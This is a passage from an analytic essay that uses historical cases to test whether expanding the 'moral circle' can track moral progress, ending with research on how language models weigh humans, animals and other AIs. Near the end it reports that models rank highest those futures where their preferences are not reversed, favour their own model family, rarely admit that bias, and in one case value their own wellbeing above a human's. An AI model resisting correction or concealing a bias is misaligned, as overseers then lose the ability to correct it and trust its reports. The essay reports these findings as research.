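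Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged the Flemish decree. In September 2020 Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, agreed with them, arguing that member states could not remove the religious exemption that EU law provides. In December the court ruled that they could. It accepted that the decree restricted religious freedom, but found it proportionate because it affected one aspect of the rite, rested on a scientific consensus about stunning, and did not restrict imports. The court also rejected the comparison with hunting, since a hunter cannot stun an animal before shooting it.

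In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld both regions' bans. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict religious practice to protect "public morals", among other aims, but does not mention animal welfare. The judges held that public morals can include concern for animals, because moral views change and people in modern democracies increasingly care about how animals live and die. They observed that values had changed and adjusted their reading of an old text, which is close to what developers want from a value-tracking system. But the change disadvantaged a minority that had not shared in it.

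The Flemish law passes the no-loser version if that minority lost a privilege, and fails if it lost moral weight. One rule from the voting cases treats a loss as a lost privilege if the losers end up equal to everyone else. Everyone in Flanders must now stun animals before slaughter, so by that rule observant Jews and Muslims lost only a privilege. But the German slaughter law of April 1933 also applied to everyone, so it would pass too. The rule ignores the fact that a general ban burdens only people who want to do what it forbids.

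Checking whether lawmakers apply their reasons consistently helps more, but it does not settle the matter. The Court of Justice found hunting and slaughter too different to compare fairly. A critic of the bans would say the exemption for hunting shows that the majority protects animals only when someone else has to give something up.

Supporters of the bans also had different motives. Animal protection groups had campaigned for them for years, and so had Vlaams Belang, a far-right party hostile to Muslim immigration. The Flemish minister responsible, Ben Weyts, belonged to a more moderate nationalist party, and the minister in Wallonia was a centrist. Both regional parliaments approved the bans by very large majorities, which included people who wanted to spare sheep pain and people who wanted to make life harder for Muslims. An AI system could not determine from the decree how many there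 were of each. The provision for reversible stunning, which has no equivalent in the 1933 law, is only weak evidence of good faith, because a hostile legislator could easily offer a concession that many believers cannot accept.

### Cow protection in India

Many Hindus revere the cow, and most Indian states restrict or ban its slaughter. Under Article 48 of India's constitution, the states are to work towards prohibiting the slaughter of cows, calves and other milk and draught cattle. Penalties vary widely, and in 2017 Gujarat raised its maximum sentence to life imprisonment. Muslims, Christians and many Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste system) eat beef where it is legal. Muslims and Dalits also do much of the work in the meat and leather trades.

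Self-appointed cow protectors patrol roads in several northern Indian states and stop lorries they suspect of carrying cattle to slaughter. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that attacks by such groups had killed at least 44 people between May 2015 and December 2018, and injured around 280 more in over a hundred incidents. Of the dead, 36 (82 per cent) were Muslims, who make up about 14 per cent of India's population. Human Rights Watch also found that police often stalled investigations and sometimes charged the victims' relatives or associates under the cow protection laws.

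Newer figures are less complete. The Centre for Study of Society and Secularism, a research group in Mumbai, relies on newspaper reports, which are likely to miss some attacks. It counted twenty-one mob lynchings in 2023 and thirteen in 2024. The 2024 attacks killed eleven people, nine of them Muslims. Not all the lynchings concerned cattle, so the count is not directly comparable with Human Rights Watch's. In August 2024 a crowd in Haryana beat Sabir Malik, a Muslim migrant worker, to death because they suspected him of eating beef. The same week, men hunting for cattle smugglers in the same state chased the car of a Hindu student, Aryan Mishra, and shot him dead.

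Concern for cows can still be sincere. Millions of nonviolent Hindus and Jains avoid beef, and many support shelters for old cattle. Gandhi wanted everyone to protect cows but opposed laws forcing non-Hindus to do so. He thought Hindus should persuade their neighbours by example, and he condemned killing people to save cows.

Many of the state laws date from the 1950s, decades before the recent wave of killings. Several states have tightened them since, but an AI system that read only the statutes would have found much the same rules before the killings as during them. Article 48 would not have helped it identify a motive either, because the article does not mention religion and begins with the aim of organising agriculture "on modern and scientific lines". In 2005 India's Supreme Court upheld a ban in Gujarat on killing bulls and bullocks of any age, partly because even an old animal produces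 useful dung.

A buffalo can suffer about as much as a cow, yet many Indian states that protect cows allow buffaloes to be slaughtered, and India is one of the world's largest exporters of buffalo meat. This difference shows that the laws protect cattle mainly for religious and economic reasons rather than because cattle can suffer. It does not show hostility to Muslims, since a devout Hindu who wished Muslims well would also protect cows and not buffaloes.

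It is also unclear how much the cows have gained. Farmers who can't sell a cow that no longer gives milk often turn it loose, and the government's 2019 livestock census counted about five million stray cattle. Many of them go hungry, eat plastic rubbish or die on the roads. An AI that took its moral weights from the statutes would record a large gain for cattle and no loss for anyone, because the statutes do not mention Muslims. If it took them from people's conduct instead, it would record a smaller gain for cattle and a severe loss for people whose neighbours suspect them of eating beef.

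### Peter Singer on killing

In Belgium and India, people with different motives supported the same rule. A single sincerely held principle can also raise the moral status of some beings and lower that of others. Peter Singer's account of why killing is wrong is the best-known example.

Singer counts comparable pain equally whoever feels it, but he treats killing differently. In *Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, he uses "person" for any being that is rational and aware of itself as existing over time. A person can want to go on living and make plans for the future, and killing frustrates those desires. A being that lives from moment to moment has no such desires, so in Singer's view killing it painlessly is usually less serious, even though it still loses whatever pleasure it would have had.

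This definition does not depend on species. Singer argues that chimpanzees and other great apes are persons, and that elephants, dolphins and some other animals may be. But a newborn baby has no idea of its own future, and some people with the most profound cognitive disabilities may never acquire one. He concludes that, other things being equal, killing a chimpanzee can be worse than killing such a human being. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), he and the philosopher Helga Kuhse argued that parents and doctors should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. He adds that killing a baby is usually a terrible wrong to the parents who love it, but this makes the baby's protection depend largely on other people.

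Singer's main argument is a challenge to anyone who wants to protect all human beings and no animals. Such a person might name a capacity that makes killing wrong. But some human beings lack any capacity demanding enough to exclude every animal, such as moral reasoning, and many animals have any capacity modest enough to include every human being, such as the ability to feel pleasure. The person must then either appeal to species itself, which Singer rejects as arbitrary, or give up the idea that all human lives have equal worth. In his 2009 article *Speciesism and Moral Status*, Singer recommends giving up that idea and letting the moral status of both humans and animals vary with their mental abilities.

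Wilson and Welch used half of this argument. Both assumed that humans who cannot bear duties or make agreements keep all their rights, and concluded that this inability is no reason to exclude an elephant. Welch took part of her reasoning from a brief that Singer co-signed, although his own theory does not guarantee such humans equal protection of their lives.

### Eva Kittay's reply

Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher, rejects the idea that a person's moral status depends on having certain mental abilities. Her daughter, Sesha, has severe cognitive disabilities and cannot speak or live without constant care. Kittay debated the subject with Singer at a conference in New York in 2008 and has written about it in several articles and in her book *Learning from My Daughter*.

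In one of her arguments, Kittay compares being human to belonging to a family. A daughter does not have to earn her place by being clever, and nobody thinks the family is prejudiced because it doesn't offer the same place to a more gifted stranger. As Kittay puts it, every human being is some mother's child, and each survived only because someone cared for them. Anyone who treats the child as worth less than others also treats the parent's care as worth less, so society cannot regard parents like Kittay as equals while placing their children below everyone else.

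Kittay also thinks that philosophers who compare disabled people with animals seldom know the people they write about. Sesha loves music, recognises the people close to her, and gives and receives affection. Someone who tested only her reasoning would miss most of what makes her life good. Kittay fears the practical consequences of such mistakes, because people who mistreat disabled people have often begun by likening them to animals.

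Singer answers that a father may save his own child before a stranger's, but that this does not give the stranger's child a lower moral status. White racists also said they felt a special bond with their own kind, and Singer sees no reason why the appeal to a bond should work for species when it fails for race. He adds that if people like Sesha have richer mental lives than philosophers assume, his own theory will give them more protection. He then asks for a morally important ability that every such person has and every pig or dog lacks.

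Kittay denies that she has to produce one, because she does not think abilities are what matters. She also distinguishes species from race, which people largely invented to rank one another. Her argument explains why human beings might owe one another special care. It is less clear that it explains what we owe to beings outside the human family, and Kittay does not claim that it fully explains how to treat animals. Singer's theory covers animals and humans in the same terms, but it leads to a conclusion about disabled human beings that most people find repugnant, and it relies on measuring minds that we understand poorly.

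### One principle, two directions

On the traditional view, every human life has the highest protection and animal lives have little. If a society moved from that view to Singer's, great apes and elephants would gain protection, and farm animals would benefit because their pain would count fully. Newborns and some profoundly disabled people would lose part of their protection against being killed.

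Singer could object that nobody's moral weight has fallen, because similar interests of all these beings still count equally. The change is in which interests they are thought to have, since he denies that a newborn has the same interest in continued life as an adult. The definition of moral weight allows this reply because it doesn't settle which interests a being has. A machine would have to decide whether a baby has an interest in its own future before it could tell whether anyone had discounted that interest. Don Marquis's argument about abortion implies that a baby has this interest.

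If the machine counts the baby's lost protection as lost weight, the no-loser version can't settle whether the change is progress. Total weight almost certainly rises, though. About 130 million babies are born each year, so roughly ten million are under four weeks old at any time. There are more than 25 billion living chickens. If all those babies fell from a weight of 1 to 0, a gain of 0.0004 per chicken would offset the loss. The change also passes the counting version if apes and chickens cross the threshold for standing and newborns stay above it.

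Wilson and Welch would prefer a principle that raises protection for some without lowering it for anyone else. They could hold that being human is enough for full protection and that being autonomous is also enough, so that elephants gain and no baby or disabled person loses. That would pass the no-loser version of the test, apart from any losses to zoos and farmers. But it treats species as a good reason to protect humans but not as a good reason to exclude elephants, and Singer would ask why species justifies protecting humans. Kittay's argument is one possible answer. A value-tracking system that learned only that autonomy is enough, from opinions about how clever elephants are, would have learned to value minds by their abilities and could apply the same standard to Sesha.

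## Gods, nobles, rivers and corporations: when removing standing looks right

Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong when Jewish Germans, Aboriginal Australians or people with profound disabilities lose standing or weight. Other losses look like improvements. Few people want Zeus to count again or German barons to recover their legal privileges, and many think the law already gives companies too much. If narrowing the circle is sometimes progress, the expansion test wrongly fails some changes. It also wrongly passes others if some additions to the circle are mistakes.

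### What the history of expansion leaves out

*The Narrowing Circle*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, collects beings that people once took seriously and now mostly ignore. The gods are the largest group. In a story from Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that Athens has neglected him. The messenger reports this, and the Athenians listen respectfully and put the matter right. Greek cities also consulted oracles on matters of state and filled the temples with gifts. In modern Iceland, people sometimes delay construction on behalf of elves, but the builders go ahead in the end.

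The dead have also lost much of their standing. In many societies, families left food and drink for their ancestors and held land in trust for them. Gwern doubts that most readers can name their great-grandparents. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that people would pray for his soul forever, and provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reports that it now has one chaplain and that Wykeham gets two prayers a year.

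Gwern exaggerates in claiming that the dead have left the circle completely. Courts still enforce most wills, and desecrating a grave is a crime in many countries. Benjamin Franklin left £2,000 in trust to grow for two centuries, and by 1990 it had become about $7 million.

Even so, Gwern raises a serious objection, that the usual history of moral progress assumes its conclusion. Defenders of this history count it as an expansion when people start to care about a new group, but leave out cases where people stop caring about gods or ancestors, on the grounds that those beings do not exist. A history edited this way would show an expanding circle whatever had happened. Gwern suggests that "shifting circle" may be a better name.

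A designer who draws up a machine's list of groups faces the same choice. Suppose a society gives up human sacrifice. If the list includes its gods, they lose the offerings they were thought to want, so the no-loser version can't classify the change as progress. The counting version may show no change, because the gods leave the circle as the victims enter it. If the designer leaves the gods out, the change passes both versions, but only because the designer has already decided that the gods don't count.

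### Witches and mice

A defender of the expanding circle can answer with an argument from the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, which Gwern also quotes. Someone had suggested to Lewis that morality must differ between ages, since the English were executing witches three hundred years earlier. Lewis replied that the reason modern people don't execute witches is that they don't believe there are any. If they thought some of their neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were killing people with the powers he gave them, they would want those neighbours executed too. Lewis thought that giving up the belief in witches may be a great advance in knowledge but is not a moral advance, just as a man who stops setting mousetraps because he thinks his house has no mice has not become kinder to mice.

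People who stop feeding a god because they concluded he doesn't exist are in the same position. They may still think a god's wishes would matter if there were one.

This answers only part of Gwern's case. Atheists are a small minority in almost every country, yet believers seldom treat a god's wishes as the ancients did. In the New Testament, Ananias and Sapphira sell some property, secretly withhold part of the proceeds from the early church, and drop dead. Gwern points out that no Christian society has made this a crime. A believer could reply that Christians now understand better what God wants, which would again be a change of belief about a fact. But they may instead give God's wishes less weight.

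Lewis's account of the witch trials is also too simple. The German Jesuit Friedrich Spee attacked the trials in 1631, though he accepted that witches existed. He argued that torture made innocent people confess. That is partly a factual claim, but Spee also thought it was wrong for the courts to put innocent lives at such risk.

The greater difficulty is that Lewis's distinction also applies to expansions. Some seventeenth-century followers of Descartes believed that animals were machines without feelings. Someone who gave up that belief and stopped beating his dog had learned a fact, just like someone who stopped hunting witches. Many defenders of slavery made false claims about the minds of enslaved people. If we discount the gods' loss of standing because it came from a change in factual belief, we should also discount part of what animals and enslaved people gained. Gwern's charge is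 fair against anyone who discounts narrowings for this reason but not expansions.

It would be odd, though, to conclude that slaveholders had sound morals and had merely made a mistake in psychology. They profited from their beliefs and had plenty of evidence that those beliefs were false. People are partly responsible for what they believe, so changes in morals and changes in factual belief are hard to separate.

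This would be even harder for a machine, because it would have to know how a society would treat a being if it held different beliefs about that being. Gwern notes that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. Americans may have come to value traitors' lives more, or they may feel safe because they have oceans on two sides and friendly neighbors on the others, and the execution statistics fit both explanations.

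### Barons, churches and pigs

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer believes that history tends towards moral improvement, but he doesn't think this improvement consists mainly of expanding the moral circle. He argues that some expansions are improper and that narrowing the circle is often right. One of his examples is hereditary nobility. Germany's constitution of 1919 abolished the privileges of the aristocracy, and Italy stopped recognising its nobles after becoming a republic in 1946.

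The nobility is a weaker counterexample than it looks. German barons lost their rank but kept their standing, which left them level with everyone else, so their loss counts as a lost privilege under the rule from the voting cases. The measurement could still give the wrong result if the designer defines a weight of 1 as the treatment barons used to get, because bringing them down to the level of commoners would then lower total weight. If 1 is instead the treatment any citizen is owed, the barons have a weight of 1 before and after, and commoners may gain. The designer therefore has to decide what full consideration involves before measuring anyone's.

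Sauer's favourite example seems to be a former church in a German wine village, which he and about twenty others rented for a weekend of cooking and drinking Riesling. He finds it hard to imagine that anyone had as much fun there when priests were threatening peasants with damnation.

It is doubtful that the church ever had standing. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo 2022) compares a human being with a painting. We may have a duty not to destroy either, but we owe it to the human being partly for her own sake and spare the painting only for the sake of people who care about it. The villagers presumably protected their church for God's sake and their own. Some of Gwern's examples, such as graves and family estates, may be similar. But a machine that inferred weights from conduct would have difficulty distinguishing the two kinds of duty, since people have punished damage to an altar as severely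 as an attack on a person.

Sauer also welcomes the end of animal trials. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy hanged a sow for killing a boy and spared her piglets for lack of proof. Gwern counts the trials as a protection that animals have lost, because the courts sometimes acquitted them. Ruiz describes the change better by separating mattering morally from being capable of wrongdoing. People stopped treating pigs as possible criminals, but pigs could still matter as much as before. A machine that read court records might still classify the change as the loss of a right to a fair trial.

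Sauer's general conclusion from such cases is much harder to accept. He expects most contractions of the circle to be justified, because people rarely withdraw moral status without a good reason. He does not count dehumanisation as an exception, because it usually portrays its victims as vicious or disgusting enemies rather than as morally neutral. That fits Nazi propaganda about Jews, but not the slave girls whom Odysseus hanged as his property. In any case, people whose destruction others welcome have lost their standing as surely as people whom others ignore, so a system that presumed contractions to be justified would be dangerous.

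### The Whanganui River

In 2017 New Zealand became the first country to make a river a legal person, according to Kelly (2020). The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* describes the Whanganui River as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes "metaphysical elements", and gives it the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of the two people who act in its name, and the government nominates the other. The parts of the riverbed that the government owned now belong to the river.

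Sauer is sure the law was an appropriate symbol of the river's importance to Māori, and he thinks it may protect the river well. But he suspects that New Zealand could have found a less animistic solution, and he doesn't think it's offensive to say that rivers aren't persons.

Many Māori would say he has misunderstood what the river is. Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for the Whanganui iwi, said in the Whanganui Chronicle that his people had always regarded the river as a single living being, including its bed, waters, fish, plants and mauri, or life force. He quoted a saying that also appears in the Act, "I am the River and the River is me". Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* explains that such laws are meant to let iwi protect their ancestors. On this view, the river had always belonged to the moral circle, and Parliament stopped ignoring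 it.

The iwi also had grievances that anyone could recognise. According to the introduction to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the government had taken control of the river, removed minerals and traditional structures from it, and diverted its headwaters to generate electricity. The settlement included $80 million in redress, according to the Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, and a $30 million fund for the river's health.

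Conservationists can support the law without believing that a river has experiences. Pollution and dams affect everything downstream, so it makes sense to treat the river as one thing. Its two representatives have a duty to promote its health, and they can take part in official decisions that affect it even when nobody's property is at risk.

However, unless the law expressly provides otherwise, it leaves existing private property rights and all rights to water unchanged. Reynecke calls the result "instrumentally hollow" and argues that legal personality let the government sidestep a Māori claim to power and property.

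The Act passes all three versions of the expansion test, because the river gains standing and no group on the list loses any. If Sauer is right about rivers, this result is wrong, though not very harmful. If Reynecke is right, the test misses something more important, since the law gave the river standing partly in place of what its people had asked for.

The river is also relevant to the elephant cases. Judge DiFiore held that legal persons can generally bear duties and that elephants cannot. But the Whanganui has duties and liabilities because two people carry them out on its behalf, and a legislature could presumably appoint people to do the same for an elephant.

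### Companies

Community Law compares the river's legal personality to that of a registered company, which has a legal identity separate from its shareholders. Sauer uses companies as his example of an improper expansion. Many people doubt that a company should count as a person in law or morals, and he argues that the idea of an expanding circle can't explain why some additions are good and others bad.

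Treating a company as a person is usually a convenience. It lets the company own a building and lets customers sue it, but nobody has to believe that the company matters for its own sake. The US Supreme Court went further in *Citizens United* (2010), holding that companies have a free-speech right to spend money on elections. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that companies have no feelings, beliefs or consciences. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the court also let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for certain contraceptives through its employees' health insurance. Justice Samuel Alito explained that giving rights to companies protects the people behind them, such as owners.

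If Alito is right, the company resembles Sebo's painting, and the court was weighing the owners' religious beliefs against the employees' interests. A machine that took its groups from the legal definition of a person would instead record the ruling as a company gaining religious freedom. It would also include the Whanganui River but not Happy the elephant.

Under the total-weight version, this mistake could be very serious. Britain has more than five million registered companies, and giving each a weight of 0.1 would offset the complete loss of standing by half a million people.

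Ruiz agrees that moral concern can go too far, perhaps by reaching entities that have no welfare or interests. He credits Gwern with the point that giving less weight to ancestors, sacred objects, tribes or nations may be progress. But Gwern uses these losses of standing to question whether there has been much progress, while Ruiz thinks some of them are progress. Nations are perhaps his best example, because a country can't feel dishonoured, yet governments have sent many people to die for their country's honour.

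### Counting only beings that have interests

A defender of the test can accept all of this and restrict the list to beings that have interests. That removes companies and churches, and also gods if no gods exist. Ending human sacrifice then passes the test, because only the victims remain on the list. The AI would judge the Whanganui law by its effects on people and fish.

To apply the restriction, the designer needs a theory of what interests are. Singer thinks that only sentient beings have them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members, so if having goals is enough, the restriction no longer excludes companies. The American philosopher Paul Taylor held that every living thing has a good of its own, which would include trees.

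The dead are another difficult case. William of Wykeham badly wanted people to pray for him. New College has harmed him if frustrating people's deepest wishes harms them even when they never know, but not if only experiences can harm people. Whether the dead can be harmed matters greatly for the total-weight version, because more than 100 billion people have died. If a society gave each of them a tenth of a living person's weight and later gave them none, total weight would fall by more than 10 billion, which is more than it would gain by raising every living human from 0 to 1.

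A designer who chooses sentience as the criterion still needs to know which beings are sentient, and experts have been badly wrong about this. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed newborns could not feel pain as adults do. A list that followed medical opinion at the time could have left out those babies' interest in avoiding pain.

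Religion raises a similar problem. A god who exists presumably has wishes, so the restriction removes gods only if the designer believes there are none, and most people in the world disagree. The designer could leave all gods off for practical reasons, but a believer could fairly ask why the machine is built as if no gods exist.

The restriction also rules out the view that a river or an ancestor matters for its own sake. It would count the government's seizure of the Whanganui as a loss only to the iwi. That loss is enough to condemn the seizure, but the restriction turns a claim about what people owe an ancestor into a claim about how strongly they feel about one, much as Germany's 1871 penal code punished cruelty to animals for the sake of onlookers. Singer would defend the restriction, and he may be right, but a designer who agrees with him has sided against many Māori before the machine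 makes any comparisons.

### Duels, bound feet and premarital sex

Even with a perfect list of the beings that count, the test would not identify moral improvements that have little to do with who is on it. The American philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Sauer quotes, objects that Singer treats morality as almost entirely about promoting other people's interests. People used to condemn all sex before marriage. Huemer thinks they were wrong, but not because they had left anyone out of consideration.

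Huemer's neatest example is duelling. The men who fought duels were firmly inside the circle, and they fought because their honour mattered. Women and children had lower status and did not have to fight. Huemer observes that if progress had meant only widening the circle, people would have encouraged women and children to duel too.

Some of the other examples are less clear. Huemer mentions the death penalty for theft, which he thinks was wrong because it was disproportionate to the crime. A machine might reasonably report that thieves gained moral weight when it ended. Sauer adds the end of foot-binding in China, which looks like a gain for girls because it spared them years of pain. But many mothers bound their daughters' feet to help them marry well. Reformers in the 1890s founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound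 feet. The promise made it safer for families to stop, even if they cared about their daughters no more than before.

The rules that Hollywood studios followed from the 1930s to the 1960s contained both kinds of taboo. Sauer notes that they banned profanity as well as "miscegenation", which meant sexual relationships between Black and white people. Dropping the ban on interracial relationships plausibly reflected a rise in the moral weight given to Black Americans, so the expansion test could detect that change. The test would miss the end of the ban on swearing, because it changed nobody's moral weight.

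Sauer suspects that even the familiar expansions may be by-products of changes in norms. People may first stop believing that tribal boundaries matter morally, and only then give outsiders more weight. If so, the test measures a consequence of the improvement and can miss improvements that don't expand the circle.

A value-tracking system that adopted only changes that passed the test would condemn premarital sex indefinitely. If it instead adopted any change that didn't fail the test, it would have accepted Hollywood's ban on swearing in the 1930s as readily as the ban's removal in the 1960s.

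## AI systems that give moral weight to AI systems

Restricting the test to beings with interests leaves open whether AI systems have any. This question is more pressing when the test is applied to an AI model's own values. Developers replace their models every few months, and each new version may weigh people, animals and AI systems slightly differently. In one respect a model is easier to test than a society, because a researcher can ask the old and new versions the same thousands of questions.

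### Reading weights off a model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two briefly described states of the world they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each option.

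They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The function Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability, which is 50 per cent when the averages are equal and approaches 100 per cent as x's average rises further above y's. If a model often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of numbers would fit its choices well. In the largest models, the chance of such a cycle was below 1 per cent.

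To compare lives, the researchers varied the quantities and fitted a utility curve for each good, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of units. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that has the same utility as a given amount of another. Suppose the curves for Japanese and American lives both have a = 1, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about 10 American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

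That is roughly the rate the researchers found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Its answers also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. In another comparison, which used years of healthy life for particular individuals, GPT-4o's answers put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They put the wellbeing of another AI agent above that of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin, but below that of everyone else on the list.

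These figures don't fit easily into the expansion test. The total-weight version needs a constant weight for each being, but on a logarithmic curve, saving 1,000 people instead of 100 adds only as much utility as saving ten instead of one. Exchange rates are also relative. If the value of an AI agent's wellbeing rises from a tenth of a person's to a fifth, either the agent's weight has doubled or the person's has halved. Under the no-loser version, the first change would count as progress and the second as regress.

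### Whether the answers show what a model values

A model that must choose between two groups of people can't answer that they matter equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on a five-point scale that included "No preference", and the model chose that answer for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, a ranking of nationalities reappeared.

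A defender of the forced-choice method can reply that an indifferent model should favour neither country once the researcher averages over both orders of the options, so a stable ranking still needs an explanation. But the size of the gaps depends heavily on the wording. In the original question, the model chooses the state of the world it would prefer, and it may interpret this as choosing the better piece of news. When the researcher states in the question that the people in the other option die, GPT-4o's rate falls from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. Letting a model reason before it answers also brings the rates much closer to one.

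The finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is fragile for a similar reason. The question offered years of healthy life to "you". GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model, valued such years much more when the recipient was "you" than when it was "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model may have answered partly as a human would, since humans wrote most of the text it learned from.

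Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models and to categories such as race and sex. Some results differed greatly between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", although both phrases describe the same people. A machine that took its list of groups from such a study could record a gain for one phrase and a loss for the other.

The rankings have held up better than the rates. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with choices between political policies and between saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit them.

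They then tested whether the rankings motivated the models. Each model wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome it was for. Work for the preferred outcome won 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Work by models told to try hard won 77 per cent of comparisons, so the judges could detect better work. Work for plainly harmful causes won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with work for no stated cause.

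This is good evidence that a model's ranking does not generally motivate its behavior. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had to allocate medicine or money, because that choice would closely resemble those in the questionnaire. A value-tracking system would need to measure both the weights a model reports and the weights it acts on, which so far seem only loosely related.

### Animals in language models

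Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested language models for prejudice against animals in three ways. First, they had a language model draft 1,003 everyday statements, which they checked by hand. In one, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket. In another, the speaker doesn't care how goose liver is made because it tastes so good. They then asked seventeen models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong.

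The answers followed Western habits. The models judged the use of animals for fur wrong in 49 per cent of cases, but for meat in only 28 per cent. They judged 69 per cent of the statements about rabbits wrong and 27 per cent of those about sheep. Newer models were not reliably more critical. The share of statements that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models judged wrong fell from 30 per cent in version 3.5 to 19 per cent in version 3.7, then rose slightly to 21 per cent in version 4. A machine that treated these percentages as moral weights would calculate that the weight of animals had fallen between versions 3.5 and 3.7.

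That conclusion would be hasty. Someone who thinks leather is acceptable would say that the models answered correctly. The statements are also all in the first person, so calling one wrong means criticising the speaker, and developers train models to be polite.

In the second part of the study, the researchers gave seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people. Six of the seven scored clearly below the human average on a scale of speciesist attitudes. But in a dilemma about two sinking boats, the models nearly always chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than either adults or children showed.

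When a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine and had equal mental abilities, all seven models showed no preference between them. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven saved the chimpanzee. Most of them also clearly preferred a more capable human to a less capable one, a preference people showed only weakly. These models seem closer to Singer than to Kittay, who fears this result for people like her daughter. But the questions drew attention to mental ability, and the researchers caution that models might give weight to any trait a question emphasises.

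In the last part, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They went along with 59 per cent of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, but objected to 95 per cent of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. A list with a single entry for animals would hide this difference, much as a single entry for women hid the exclusion of Aboriginal women in 1902.

### How models treat other models

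Models increasingly work with other models, so researchers can also observe how they treat each other. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models from 2026 in seven simulated workplaces and looked for signs of what they call welfare regard, a disposition to consider another being's good for its own sake. Having this disposition toward a being is close to giving it moral standing.

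In one setting, a model managed a second model whose code had received abusive reviews, and the researchers checked whether the manager comforted it. In another, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another model could finish its work. In a third, a user asked the model to design experiments that might distress other models, for example by giving them impossible tasks. In 29 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 included a way for the subject to leave. GPT-5.5 did so in 18 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2 per cent.

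Claude showed the most concern on average and GPT the least, but the order varied by setting. Grok 4.3 almost never comforted anyone, yet it gave up its place in the queue most often. Claude did more for other models when helping required a smaller sacrifice and when the recipient was larger or expressed more distress.

Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent concern. A model may add an exit to an experiment because it has learned to avoid anything that resembles harm, or give up its place in a queue because cooperation usually brings better results. Its motives are harder to observe than its conduct, as was also the case with the German animal laws of 1933.

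### A new version of a model

Suppose a developer compares an old version of a model with its successor. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Size | Weight in old version | Weight in new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 7 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People who don't use AI | 1 billion | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| AI systems | 200 million running copies | 0 | 0.3 |

With the threshold for standing at 0.1, the number of groups with standing rises from two to three, so the new version passes the counting version of the test. It also passes the total-weight version, because AI systems gain 200 million × 0.3 = 60 million units, while people who don't use AI lose 1 billion × 0.03 = 30 million. The no-loser version is inconclusive.

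The total-weight result depends on how many copies are running. With exactly 100 million copies, the gains and losses cancel out, and with fewer, the change is regress. Holding group sizes fixed across the comparison prevents the problem with chickens but doesn't help much here, because the developer can start more copies beforehand, much faster than a country's population can grow.

It is also unclear what counts as one AI being. Chickens can be counted as individual organisms, but there is no comparable basis for counting software. If a model is one being however many copies of it are running, AI systems gain 0.3 units in total and the change clearly fails the test. If every conversation is a separate being, the figure of 200 million may be far too low.

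If the developer later decides that the new weights were a mistake and restores the old ones, both versions of the test that counted the change as progress would count the correction as regress, because the number of groups with standing and the total weight would both fall. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences, so the model's own answers might also count against the correction.

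### The problem of an interested judge

If a value-tracking system runs the test on its own values, it belongs to the group that gains moral weight. Cassel and colleagues provide some evidence that this could matter. Claude and Gemini showed more concern for models of their own family than for others, while Grok showed less for other copies of Grok. Average differences reached 13 percentage points, but in a single setting one model's concern varied by as much as 75 points depending on the recipient.

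Asking Claude about its bias would not reliably reveal it. When the other model was also a Claude, Claude acknowledged in 10 per cent of cases that this influenced it, and denied it in 3 per cent. In most of the rest, it didn't mention the other model's identity.

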